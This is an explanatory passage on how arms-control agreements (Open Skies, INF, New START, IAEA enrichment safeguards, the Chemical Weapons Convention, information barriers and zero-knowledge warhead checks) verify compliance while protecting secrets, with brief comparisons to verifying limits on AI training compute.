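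The Americans did not need to look inside a silo, and the Soviets gave up part of their allowance to keep the contents private. A similar rule for AI would count a data centre as performing the largest training run its chips could handle, whatever they were actually doing. It would protect the weights completely. But a company that used its chips only to answer customers' questions would use up its country's allowance as fast as one that trained models.

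### The Open Skies Treaty of 1992

Most countries had no satellites. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea and extended it to the allies of both sides, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. The treaty did not enter into force until January 2002. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) attributes the delay mainly to a deadlock between Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament, but also to Russian officers who feared espionage. Members made more than 400 trial flights while they waited.

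The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets how many flights each state must accept each year. The number was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. A state may not make more flights than it must accept, and no state may make more than half of the flights that another must accept.

Visitors give the host country at least 72 hours' notice, naming the crew and the airport. They hand over the route only after they arrive, at least 24 hours before take-off, and it can include any point in the country, even closed military airspace. The host has four hours to accept the route or propose changes, and it can propose changes only because of weather, the state of the airfields or a breach of the treaty's rules. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the visitors can go home without losing a flight from their quota.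 Unless the host agrees, the aircraft may not circle a site or cross its own path. The visitors have 96 hours from arrival to finish the flight.

Before take-off, up to ten inspectors from the host country have eight hours to search the aircraft, according to the treaty annexes in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*. They can use X-ray equipment and a video probe that reaches behind panels. They check that the sensors match those the members have already certified, and that the aircraft carries no forbidden equipment, such as a device for recording radio signals. Covers block the cameras on the way into the country, and the crew can remove them only from outside the aircraft. During the flight, the host can have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor at each sensor station. The host may also insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the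 visitors inspect the sensors.

The crew may not transmit pictures from the air. The two sides seal the film together, and each can send officials to watch the other develop it. The host has a right to a copy. If the visitors' aircraft produces two original negatives, the host chooses which one to keep, so the visitors cannot reserve the better one. Any other member can also ask for copies.

The 1992 rules provide most of the demonstrable control that Eisenhower's plan lacked, because the host can examine the instrument, watch it work and see what it recorded. They also require every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so an inspecting country doesn't have to risk revealing secret technology when it opens its equipment to the host.

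| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | 30 cm | Detailed photographs in daylight |
| Video camera | 30 cm | Pictures that the crew can watch live |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Heat from engines and machinery |
| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 m | Images at night or through cloud |

Treaty members could have used all four types of sensor, but by the end of 2021 they were using only optical and video cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

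### What a 30-centimetre picture shows

Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate. To measure it, an aircraft photographs groups of black and white bars on the ground. The width of the narrowest bar that analysts can pick out in the photograph is the camera's resolution from that height. A camera that resolves 30 cm from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 cm from 1,000 metres, so the members set a minimum height for each type of aircraft and its cameras.

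In a digital picture of an army base's vehicle park where each pixel covers a 30 cm square of ground, a family car fills about 15 pixels by 6, so an analyst can see its outline and tell it from a lorry. A tank's hull covers roughly 23 by 12, enough to show the turret. A person seen from above covers two or three pixels and looks like a dot. The writing on a crate falls within a few pixels and can't be seen. A camera usually needs pixels slightly smaller than 30 cm to separate bars of that width, so pixel size and ground resolution are close but not identical.

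The limit on resolution protects technology even when it stands in the open. Some military radars have a flat face covered with small antennas. At a frequency of 10 gigahertz, the antennas are typically about 1.5 cm apart, so about 400 of them would blur into one square of the grid. An analyst could count the radars and roughly measure their faces, but could not copy the layout of the antennas.

A good deal remains visible from the air. *Open Skies*, a 1996 guide from the Federation of American Scientists, warned American companies that a skilled analyst could learn trade secrets from the layout of a plant, its power supply, its ventilation or its cooling ponds. It often recommended covering a sensitive object or moving it indoors before the flight. To give facilities time to do this, the Pentagon had a system that could alert them as soon as the 72-hour notice arrived.

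A state that is cheating can use the same three days to hide something illegal. The procedure therefore suits limits on things a state cannot quickly move or cover, such as airfields, silos and large buildings, but would be a poor way to check a ban on a particular kind of truck.

### What cameras miss from above

None of these sensors can see inside a solid building. An infrared scanner can detect machinery running under a camouflage net, but not what the machinery makes. A photograph of a bunker cannot show whether it holds warheads or spare parts.

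In August 1955, Bulganin made a broader objection, that the two countries were so vast that "one can conceal anything" from aerial photography (Boulden, *Open Skies*, 1990). He was too pessimistic about silos and airfields, which both sides later counted from space, but his point holds better for objects that fit in a shed or travel by road. If images show a missile launcher in a forest on Monday and one 200 km away on Wednesday, an analyst may not know whether there are two launchers or one.

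Even a clear picture may not show what an activity is for. In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellites photographed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. The Russian government said they were there for exercises and denied planning an invasion. The pictures made the denial hard to believe, but they could not prove that the forces would cross the border. Similarly, satellite images can show a data centre's building and cooling equipment but not what its chips are calculating.

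### Why the United States and Russia left

US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left on 22 November. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) reproduces his reasons. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. It had also refused flights within 10 km of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty keeps aircraft 10 km away from non-member countries, and Russia applied this rule because it recognises both regions as independent states. In 2019, Russia also refused an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise.

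The first two restrictions hid less than one might expect. Spitzer thinks a single 500 km flight in good weather could photograph most of the known military sites in Kaliningrad, and he points out that a panoramic camera at high altitude can photograph ground well over 10 km to the side. The refused flight over the exercise is more troubling, because the treaty should reveal unusual troop movements. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia cited safety concerns and said the Americans had rejected another time slot.

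Pompeo also accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets in the United States and Europe. William Evanina, a senior American counterintelligence official, welcomed the withdrawal for a similar reason in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*, saying Russia had collected intelligence on civilian infrastructure. There was little public evidence of targeting, but the accusation is hard to refute because any good photograph of a power station could help someone attack it. The treaty requires members to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, but it has no procedure for checking what an analyst later does with them.

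Cost was also a factor. Senator Tom Cotton said leaving the Open Skies Treaty would save nearly a quarter of a billion dollars on the American aircraft fleet (NPR 2020).

Russia then worried that America's allies would keep flying over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. It asked the remaining members for legally binding promises not to share the pictures, and for guarantees that its own aircraft could still fly over American bases in Europe. Graef reports that 16 European states rejected Russia's deadline of 1 January 2021 but offered to keep talking. Russia left on 18 December 2021. The members had no way of controlling copies of the film that was comparable to their controls on cameras.

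*Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) blamed the United States for the treaty's decline, but also said that the treaty had served well to build confidence. The ministry counted 1,580 flights under the treaty, 646 of them by Russia, and estimated that the US and Russian withdrawals would reduce the area open to flights by about 80%.

The treaty remains in force among the other members, of which Graef counted 32. Those in NATO do not fly over one another, so they have few countries left to observe. Bosnia and Herzegovina still receives flights. Its defence ministry announced a German flight for May 2026 (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*) and a Romanian one for September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*). In both cases, Bosnian specialists were to examine the sensors first,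 and Bosnian escorts were to join the crew.

### Whether commercial satellites make the flights unnecessary

In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying upgrades to the American Open Skies aircraft because satellite pictures were so easy to get, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The argument has since become stronger. Companies have sold satellite pictures with pixels of about 30 cm since the mid-2010s, close to the treaty's limit for cameras. A satellite needs no permission and can photograph the same site many times a month, so it is better than an aircraft for finding a new missile base.

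Davis gives some reasons to keep the aircraft. Clouds and fixed orbits restrict what satellites can see, and in 2020 most members had little or no access to them. The aircraft's advantages are real, but commercial sales and radar satellites have reduced them.

A better argument for the flights, which Spitzer emphasises, is that both sides receive the same pictures and have little reason to dispute their authenticity. A government accused of a violation can call a rival's satellite picture old or fake, but this is much harder when its own experts inspected the camera, its officials were on the aircraft and it has a copy of the film. Small states benefit most from this. When the United States left the treaty, the US Department of Defense offered in its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* to look into giving allies more imagery, but Washington would then choose what those allies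 saw.

The practical value of shared photographs is harder to judge. They could not resolve disputes over whether Abkhazia was a country or whether Germany was allowed to pass its photographs to the United States, and such disputes did much of the damage to the Open Skies Treaty. Flights can also serve purposes largely unrelated to the photographs. In December 2018 the United States flew over Ukraine at Kyiv's request and said it was doing so to show support.

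Commercial and military satellites probably make overflights a waste of money for a rich country that only wants to know what a rival is building. But an international body that has to rule on an alleged violation needs evidence that the accused state will find hard to dismiss, and a few jointly supervised flights could supply it even if satellites had found the site first.

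## How on-site inspectors are kept away from sensitive technology

Satellites can find a missile launcher, but they cannot show what is inside its sealed canister. This became a practical problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, but could keep the SS-25, which carried one warhead and had a range of about 10,500 km. It planned to station SS-25s at some of the old SS-20 bases.

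The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles both travelled by road in canisters. Their first stages were identical, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, although the treaty called such stages "outwardly similar". American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Opening every canister would have revealed which missile was inside, but it would also have repeatedly shown the Americans the newest Soviet missile.

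### Neutrons through a canister wall

The two governments agreed to count neutrons instead. The plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, and many of them pass through the wall of a canister. A missile with three warheads produces a different pattern from a missile with one.

To set a benchmark, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989, measured the neutrons outside the canisters, and had its Soviet escorts confirm the readings. At later inspections, the team set up its detector beside each canister while the hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading came within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Regardless of the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

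A 50% tolerance was enough because the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. If an SS-25 gave 100 counts, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give roughly 300. The detector counted neutrons without sorting them by energy, so the readings revealed little about a warhead's design.

A cheating state might have wrapped an SS-20's warheads in material that absorbs neutrons, and the random opening helped guard against this. If one of the nine launchers at a base held a disguised SS-20, a single visit had a one in nine chance of exposing it. That is a low chance of catching one missile, but a state would need to hide many to gain much, and each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years.

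*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that the neutron check was the treaty's only provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The treaty limited missiles, and each side could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles, so nobody had to prove that a particular object was a real warhead, which is a much harder task.

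The rules did not prevent every dispute. American inspectors permanently monitored the gate of the factory at Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25, and could X-ray canisters as they left. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent several missiles out without X-rays while the two sides were still arguing over how the machine should operate. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, the 9M729, it relied on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

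### One New START inspection, from notice to count

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range missiles and counted each type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors only had to check that a missile carried no more than that number. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this change as a significant improvement. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the monitoring system as a whole as cheaper and simpler than START's.

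Under New START, American inspectors who wanted to check a Russian silo base gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in Russia, but named the base only after they landed. Within an hour of learning the name, Russia had to apply the restrictions in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, which barred it from moving missiles or large containers off the site, opening closed silo doors, or starting work on the warheads.

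Once the team reached the base, Russian officers told it how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile to check, so the officers had to commit to a figure for every missile without knowing which one the inspectors would pick.

The inspectors had to be sure they were at the right silo. Russia supplied the satellite-navigation receivers and could in principle have rigged them. The team therefore tested each receiver at two surveyed points near the airport, one chosen by the escort and the other by an inspector. The team then kept the receivers sealed in a case until it reached the silo. A reading within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude counted as a match, which allows a north-south error of about 370 metres.

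The inspectors watched the rim of the silo from within 50 metres as the door opened, and could keep watching until the missile's front section came out. START had the same rule. According to the US State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, its purpose was to ensure that nobody removed a warhead from the launcher during the preparations.

The front section holds the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. After the crew lifted the section out, each member of a small group had up to three minutes to look at the top of the missile and confirm that the whole section had come off. The team then followed the vehicle carrying the section to a building, which inspectors had the right to check beforehand for spare warheads.

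Then the inspectors went outside and watched or sealed the exits while the Russian crew took off the nose shroud and put a cover over each reentry vehicle. The covers hid the vehicles' exact shape and surface, and the crew could also cover the platform that held the vehicles. Covers could be soft or hard, but they could not interfere with the count. The inspectors could measure the hard covers before the crew put them on, so a large cover could not easily hide two reentry vehicles.

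Finally, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five metres away. If Russia had said the missile carried four warheads, they should see four cones. Before leaving, they could look around the room and under the shroud in case the crew had set a fifth warhead aside.

The front section sometimes carried an object that the hosts said was not nuclear. The inspectors could challenge this, and the hosts could use a neutron detector to answer them. The escort first measured the natural background twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and took the average, *B*. The object passed if the average of two readings beside it was no higher than

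*B* + 4√*B*

Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages *B* typically varies by about √*B*. Averaging two counts halves the variance, and subtracting one such average from another doubles it again, so the difference between object and background also varies by about √*B*. The rule's margin was therefore four standard deviations, which put the limit at 140 for a background of 100 counts. A harmless object would exceed that limit roughly once in 30,000 tests. An unshielded warhead containing 4 kg of weapons plutonium would add several thousand counts in 100 seconds from a metre away.

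This test worked well for plutonium but would be much weaker against a warhead made only of highly enriched uranium, which gives off few neutrons. The test only had to show that an object was not a warhead, so the hosts could keep the detector away from every real warhead on the missile.

The inspectors normally brought the detector, and the Russian escort operated it. Before a model was first used, Russia could buy a specimen or examine one for up to 30 days, and could partly take it apart. The Americans locked approved detectors in sealed containers and tested them again before each inspection. These steps let both sides confirm that the detector measured what it should and nothing else. The escort also took the photographs, using the host's camera.

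Inspectors had no right to open anything after a failed test. They recorded the result in the inspection report, with photographs if necessary, and their government could take it to a joint commission. This protected the host better than the INF rule, under which a bad reading meant opening the canister, but it also allowed a determined cheat to dispute the result.

In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russian covers had sometimes prevented START inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more than its permitted number of warheads. The later New START treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and it allowed each side only ten inspections a year of bases with deployed missiles or bombers. If Russia had overloaded 5% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them.

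The inspections ended for political reasons. The pandemic first halted them in 2020, and they never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors to nuclear sites during the confrontation over Ukraine. The treaty and its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers expired on 5 February 2026.

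No agreement has replaced those limits or the inspections. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds that no negotiations on a successor have begun. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Washington and Moscow still observe some older arrangements described in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Under one of these, they notify each other of missile launches, but the notices do not include how many warheads are in a silo.

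### Two hours' notice at a centrifuge hall

A missile crew can cover sensitive parts during an inspection, but the sensitive technology at a uranium enrichment plant fills the building. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that slightly separates uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238, and a plant connects thousands of them in groups called cascades.

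Owners of centrifuge plants want to hide the rotors, the bearings and the way the centrifuges are connected, because rival companies and governments that want a nuclear bomb would like to know these details. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. An inspector who learned these details could also spread the technology that inspections were supposed to contain.

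The perimeter checks the United States proposed in 1964 relied partly on electricity meters. Centrifuges use only a few percent as much electricity as the older plants for the same work, so the meters became a much weaker check. Centrifuge plants can also switch more quickly to making bomb material. Making enough for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant that can do a million units a year does that much work in less than two days, although its operators would need to rearrange the cascades first or feed the uranium through repeatedly.

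The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, therefore wanted to see inside. Governments and inspectors argued about this for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The host countries were also divided. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business, and by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

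In November 1980, six countries with gas centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, to find a common approach to safeguards. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that they took two and a half years to settle on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, but could also arrive without warning and ask to enter them.

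The plant had to admit inspectors within about two hours. They could make 4 to 12 such visits a year at a plant of the size above. Escorts led them along an agreed route, where they could compare the pipes with drawings, look for unexpected valves or cylinders, and measure radiation from the pipes, but they could not open a centrifuge. Two hours is enough time to put away documents and cover a control panel, but it is much less likely to be enough to restore altered pipework and remove every sign of what the cascade was making.

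### What goes in must come out

Inspectors at enrichment plants rely mainly on accounting for nuclear material rather than on knowing how the centrifuges work. IAEA guidance for designers of these plants describes a "material balance area", a zone in which inspectors can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235. It declares that it turns this into fuel at 4.5% and waste, called tails, at 0.25%. The amounts of product *P* and tails *W*, in kilograms, must satisfy two equations, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

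*P* + *W* = 1,000

0.045*P* + 0.0025*W* = 7.11

The solution is about 108.5 kg of product and 891.5 kg of tails. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders, analyse samples from them, and allow for any uranium still in the pipes. If someone steals 10 kg of product, the total weight is too low. If the thief replaces it with 10 kg of tails, the total weight is correct, but 0.425 kg of uranium-235 is still missing. Inspectors can detect either theft without learning how fast the rotors spin.

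The difficulty is measurement error. A plant that does a million separative work units a year, producing this fuel and these tails, takes in about 9.5 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA expects an error of around 0.2% in the balance at an enrichment plant, or about 19 kg here. It treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. A loss of that size would be only 1.3 times the expected error, so it could easily be mistaken for measurement error. Some plants are several times larger and have larger errors.

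A material balance can also show no discrepancy while the operators are cheating. If they secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it and remove all of it, every kilogram in the official books is still accounted for. The visits to the cascade hall are meant to detect this, because an inspector may find the extra cylinder or the pipe that connects it.

Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with small cotton cloths to collect microscopic uranium particles. These particles form when uranium gas leaks from equipment and reacts with moisture in the air, and a laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a single particle. A plant that enriches uranium only to 4.5% should have no particles enriched to 60%, and no plant can be confident of cleaning up every particle. Inspectors can learn the level of enrichment from the particles, but very little about the machines that produced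 it.

Swipe samples can show that somebody enriched uranium to a high level, but they can't show by themselves who did it or where. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran. Iran said the contamination had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. By 2005 the agency had compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, and its findings largely supported Iran's explanation.

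If the IAEA cannot resolve a question, it can ask for a special inspection. Its board of member states can then report the host to the UN Security Council. Neither step gives inspectors access if the host refuses. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran stopped sending accounts of its nuclear material after the military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and that by 3 September inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency warned that the longer it went without checking the declared stocks, the less it could say about whether Iran had diverted any.

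### Managed access and the duty to answer another way

Inspectors of a declared enrichment plant know in advance what they will find and where they may walk, but those investigating a suspected secret weapons site have no agreed route. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for agreements giving inspectors wider access, use managed access for such inspections. The host may restrict what inspectors see, but must still help them answer the question they came to investigate.

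Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, though inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. At a large site, it may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

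Chemical companies mostly want to protect recipes, catalysts and operating conditions. A full analysis of a sample could reveal these, so the host can limit the test to checking for listed weapons chemicals, their ingredients and their breakdown products. The inspectors' instrument separates the chemicals in a sample and breaks their molecules into fragments. A computer then tries to identify each chemical by comparing the masses of its fragments with those in a library. If the library contains only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors don't learn what else is in the sample.

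Some of these chemicals last for years. In 1992 investigators collected soil from bomb craters in the Kurdish village of Birjinni, which Iraqi aircraft had attacked four years earlier, and British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in it. Washing a floor just before an inspection may therefore do little to hide production. A state has a better chance of hiding it if it makes its agents in new equipment and then removes the equipment.

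The host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it hides has no connection with the suspected violation. It is largely up to the host, which knows best what it can safely show, to find a substitute for full access. For example, a company that refuses to let inspectors examine a reactor vessel might lift part of the cover, let one inspector look in from the door, or allow a swab from the outlet pipe. The inspectors report how far the host cooperated, and the convention's executive council, a group of member states, decides what conclusions to draw.

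The Additional Protocol contains a similar bargain. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, but the restrictions must not stop the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. At some sites, a host that cannot give access must try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. The IAEA must also "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets", according to the preamble to Britain's agreement (UK government, 2024).

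It is hard to say how well these rules would work in a serious dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Other governments could have forced a visit by requesting a challenge inspection but chose not to, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have strengthened Syria's denials.

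The IAEA's experience at Parchin, an Iranian military site, shows how delay can weaken an inspection. In 2012 the agency asked to see a building where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Satellite pictures then showed Iranians demolishing structures and moving soil. In 2015, under a special arrangement, Iranian staff took swipe samples while the agency monitored them. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency said the work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

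### What the arrangements have in common

Each arrangement lets inspectors count or test something inside a boundary that both sides accept, and depends on any cheating leaving a physical trace.

| Arrangement | What inspectors count or test | Boundary | Trace of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF neutron check | Missiles in canisters | The former SS-20 base | Neutrons from extra warheads |
| New START | Reentry vehicles on one missile | The silo, then a guarded room | An extra cone, or neutrons from a supposedly harmless object |
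| Enrichment plants | Kilograms of uranium and uranium-235 | The material balance area | Missing uranium or highly enriched particles |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Samples from chosen buildings | A perimeter with watched exits | Residues of weapons chemicals |

The chemical case fits least well because inspectors look for the presence of a substance and have no total to check, so they rely more on residues. At an enrichment plant, an accurate count of the material can expose a theft that leaves no unusual particles, and swipe samples can reveal enrichment missing from the accounts.

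Securing the area around an inspected item matters as much as the method used to inspect it. Inspectors could accept New START's covers over warheads because they had watched the silo, searched the room and guarded its doors, so no warhead could have been removed unnoticed. Without those steps, counting the covered cones would have proved very little about how many warheads the missile had carried that morning. None of the methods works for an undeclared second plant or stockpile unless other evidence leads inspectors to it.

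AI training meets some of these conditions. Inspectors could count chips, at least in a building they know about, and a data centre has walls. The trace is harder to find. Help Net Security argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron signal, because a model's code and weights give no outward sign of how it will behave. That is fair about behaviour, but verifying a limit on the amount of training requires a different signal. The same article notes that computing leaves a measurable footprint.

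However, much of that footprint disappears when the run ends. A centrifuge hall that has made bomb material may retain evidence of it for years, but a chip used for three months in a banned training run can be switched to ordinary customer queries the next day, and an inspector who examines it then may find nothing unusual. The lasting product of the run is the weights, which the host will not show. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the computing while it happens, or rely on records that the host cannot secretly alter.

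## How a secret object can be measured without being revealed

New START inspectors counted covered cones without testing whether each one was a warhead. They had little reason to test, because a state that puts a dummy on its own missile only weakens itself. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would give them a reason to use dummies. A state that had promised to destroy 500 warheads could deliver 500 dummies and keep the real ones, and covers would help hide the substitution, so inspectors would need to know what was in each sealed container.

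Inspectors could use radiation to tell whether a warhead is real. Plutonium gives off neutrons, as well as gamma rays at characteristic energies, and inspectors with good detectors can use the two together to work out which isotopes are present and how much there is. With an outside source of neutrons, they could also take a picture of the interior, much like an X-ray. But a measurement good enough to expose a careful fake also reveals much about the real weapon. Someone who had it could learn how to build a similar warhead or defend against one.

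### The information barrier

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002. Under their Trilateral Initiative, the two countries would place surplus weapon plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring without revealing its classified characteristics. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could measure a weapon part freely but could not pick up anything secret, and found none. They decided instead to put ordinary, intrusive detectors behind an information barrier, which releases only an agreed result.

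The device had to determine whether the container held plutonium, whether there was less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons plutonium, and whether the plutonium weighed more than an agreed minimum.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The operator places the container in a shielded enclosure and starts the measurement with a simple switch, the only kind of command the system accepts. One detector sorts gamma rays by energy, and another counts neutrons that arrive almost together, which indicates that nuclei are splitting. A computer calculates the plutonium's isotopic ratio and mass, compares them with the thresholds, and shows yes or no. The computer has no hard drive, nobody can rewrite its program, and it keeps the measurements only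 in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate security circuit cuts the power.

Inspectors can also use an open mode, in which they see all the data from unclassified samples. The security circuits connect to the detectors and the computer only through the power supply, so a host would find it hard to rig the device to give correct results only in open mode.

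In 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a version with six tests. The Americans measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, then a real weapon component in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the samples to be remeasured, this time in secure mode, to see whether the answers matched those from open mode.

Shea writes that the two governments were close to a model agreement by November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest and the project ended the next year. Smith and MacArthur (2019) report in *AVNG* that the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF later built the device, known as AVNG, with American money and demonstrated it in 2009.

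### Two fears about one box

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes certification from authentication. In certification, the host makes sure that the measuring device does not leak secrets. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that the device works as designed and that its readings are genuine.

These checks conflict. The host will not want inspectors to take home a computer that has processed a warhead's data, in case some trace of the data remains. But the device usually stays with the host before an inspection, which gives the host time to alter it. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser says in an interview with Davinroy that the host will insist on using its own electronics, which are very hard to authenticate.

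In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing a device together to ease both fears. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that each country built a prototype from standard commercial parts. The device showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if there was none or too little, then deleted its data.

Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and then examine the removed one. Suppose the host supplies ten circuit boards and has rigged one of them. The inspectors pick one board at random for the device and take the other nine apart. The rigged board has a one in ten chance of going into the device, and otherwise the inspectors get to examine it. The host's secret data is protected because the inspectors never examine the board that processes it. But random selection deters cheating only if the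 inspectors can recognise a rigged board.

In a 2009 exercise, both prototypes worked on a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt. The host supplied all the equipment for the dismantlement area, and the inspectors did not try to authenticate it. According to the UK government (2012), the host again supplied and ran the equipment at a British site the following year, but agreed to random selection. The inspectors learned so little about the building and the containers that they could not rule out a trick, and they left without a plan for using the detector.

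*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests of a device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team wrote the device's software in two programming languages to see which was easier to authenticate. The two governments still called the device a research tool and said it would be difficult to use in practice.

Ordinary faults also cause trouble. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could have seen what was wrong. In a real inspection, the two sides would have had to argue over whether a bad result came from a fault or a fake.

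### Checking attributes or matching a template

All these devices check attributes, which are a few agreed properties such as a minimum mass. The host knows the thresholds, so it knows which fakes will pass. The 2000 demonstration set the minimum at 500 grams of plutonium. If a warhead contained 4 kg, a host could put slightly more than 500 grams in the container, pass the test, and keep nearly 3.5 kg.

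Inspectors can instead compare each item with a template, a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. To pass, a fake must resemble the warhead in everything the instrument measures. But the fingerprint is secret, and somebody must first establish that the reference warhead is real. The Trilateral partners avoided both problems by confirming only that a container held weapons plutonium. They did not try to show that the plutonium was in a warhead or had come from one.

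### Making the secret cancel out

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted the accuracy of a template without recording the fingerprint at all. Their method, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applies the cryptographic idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects.

Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two buckets now hold equal numbers, so did the bags, but Bob still does not know how many marbles were in them.

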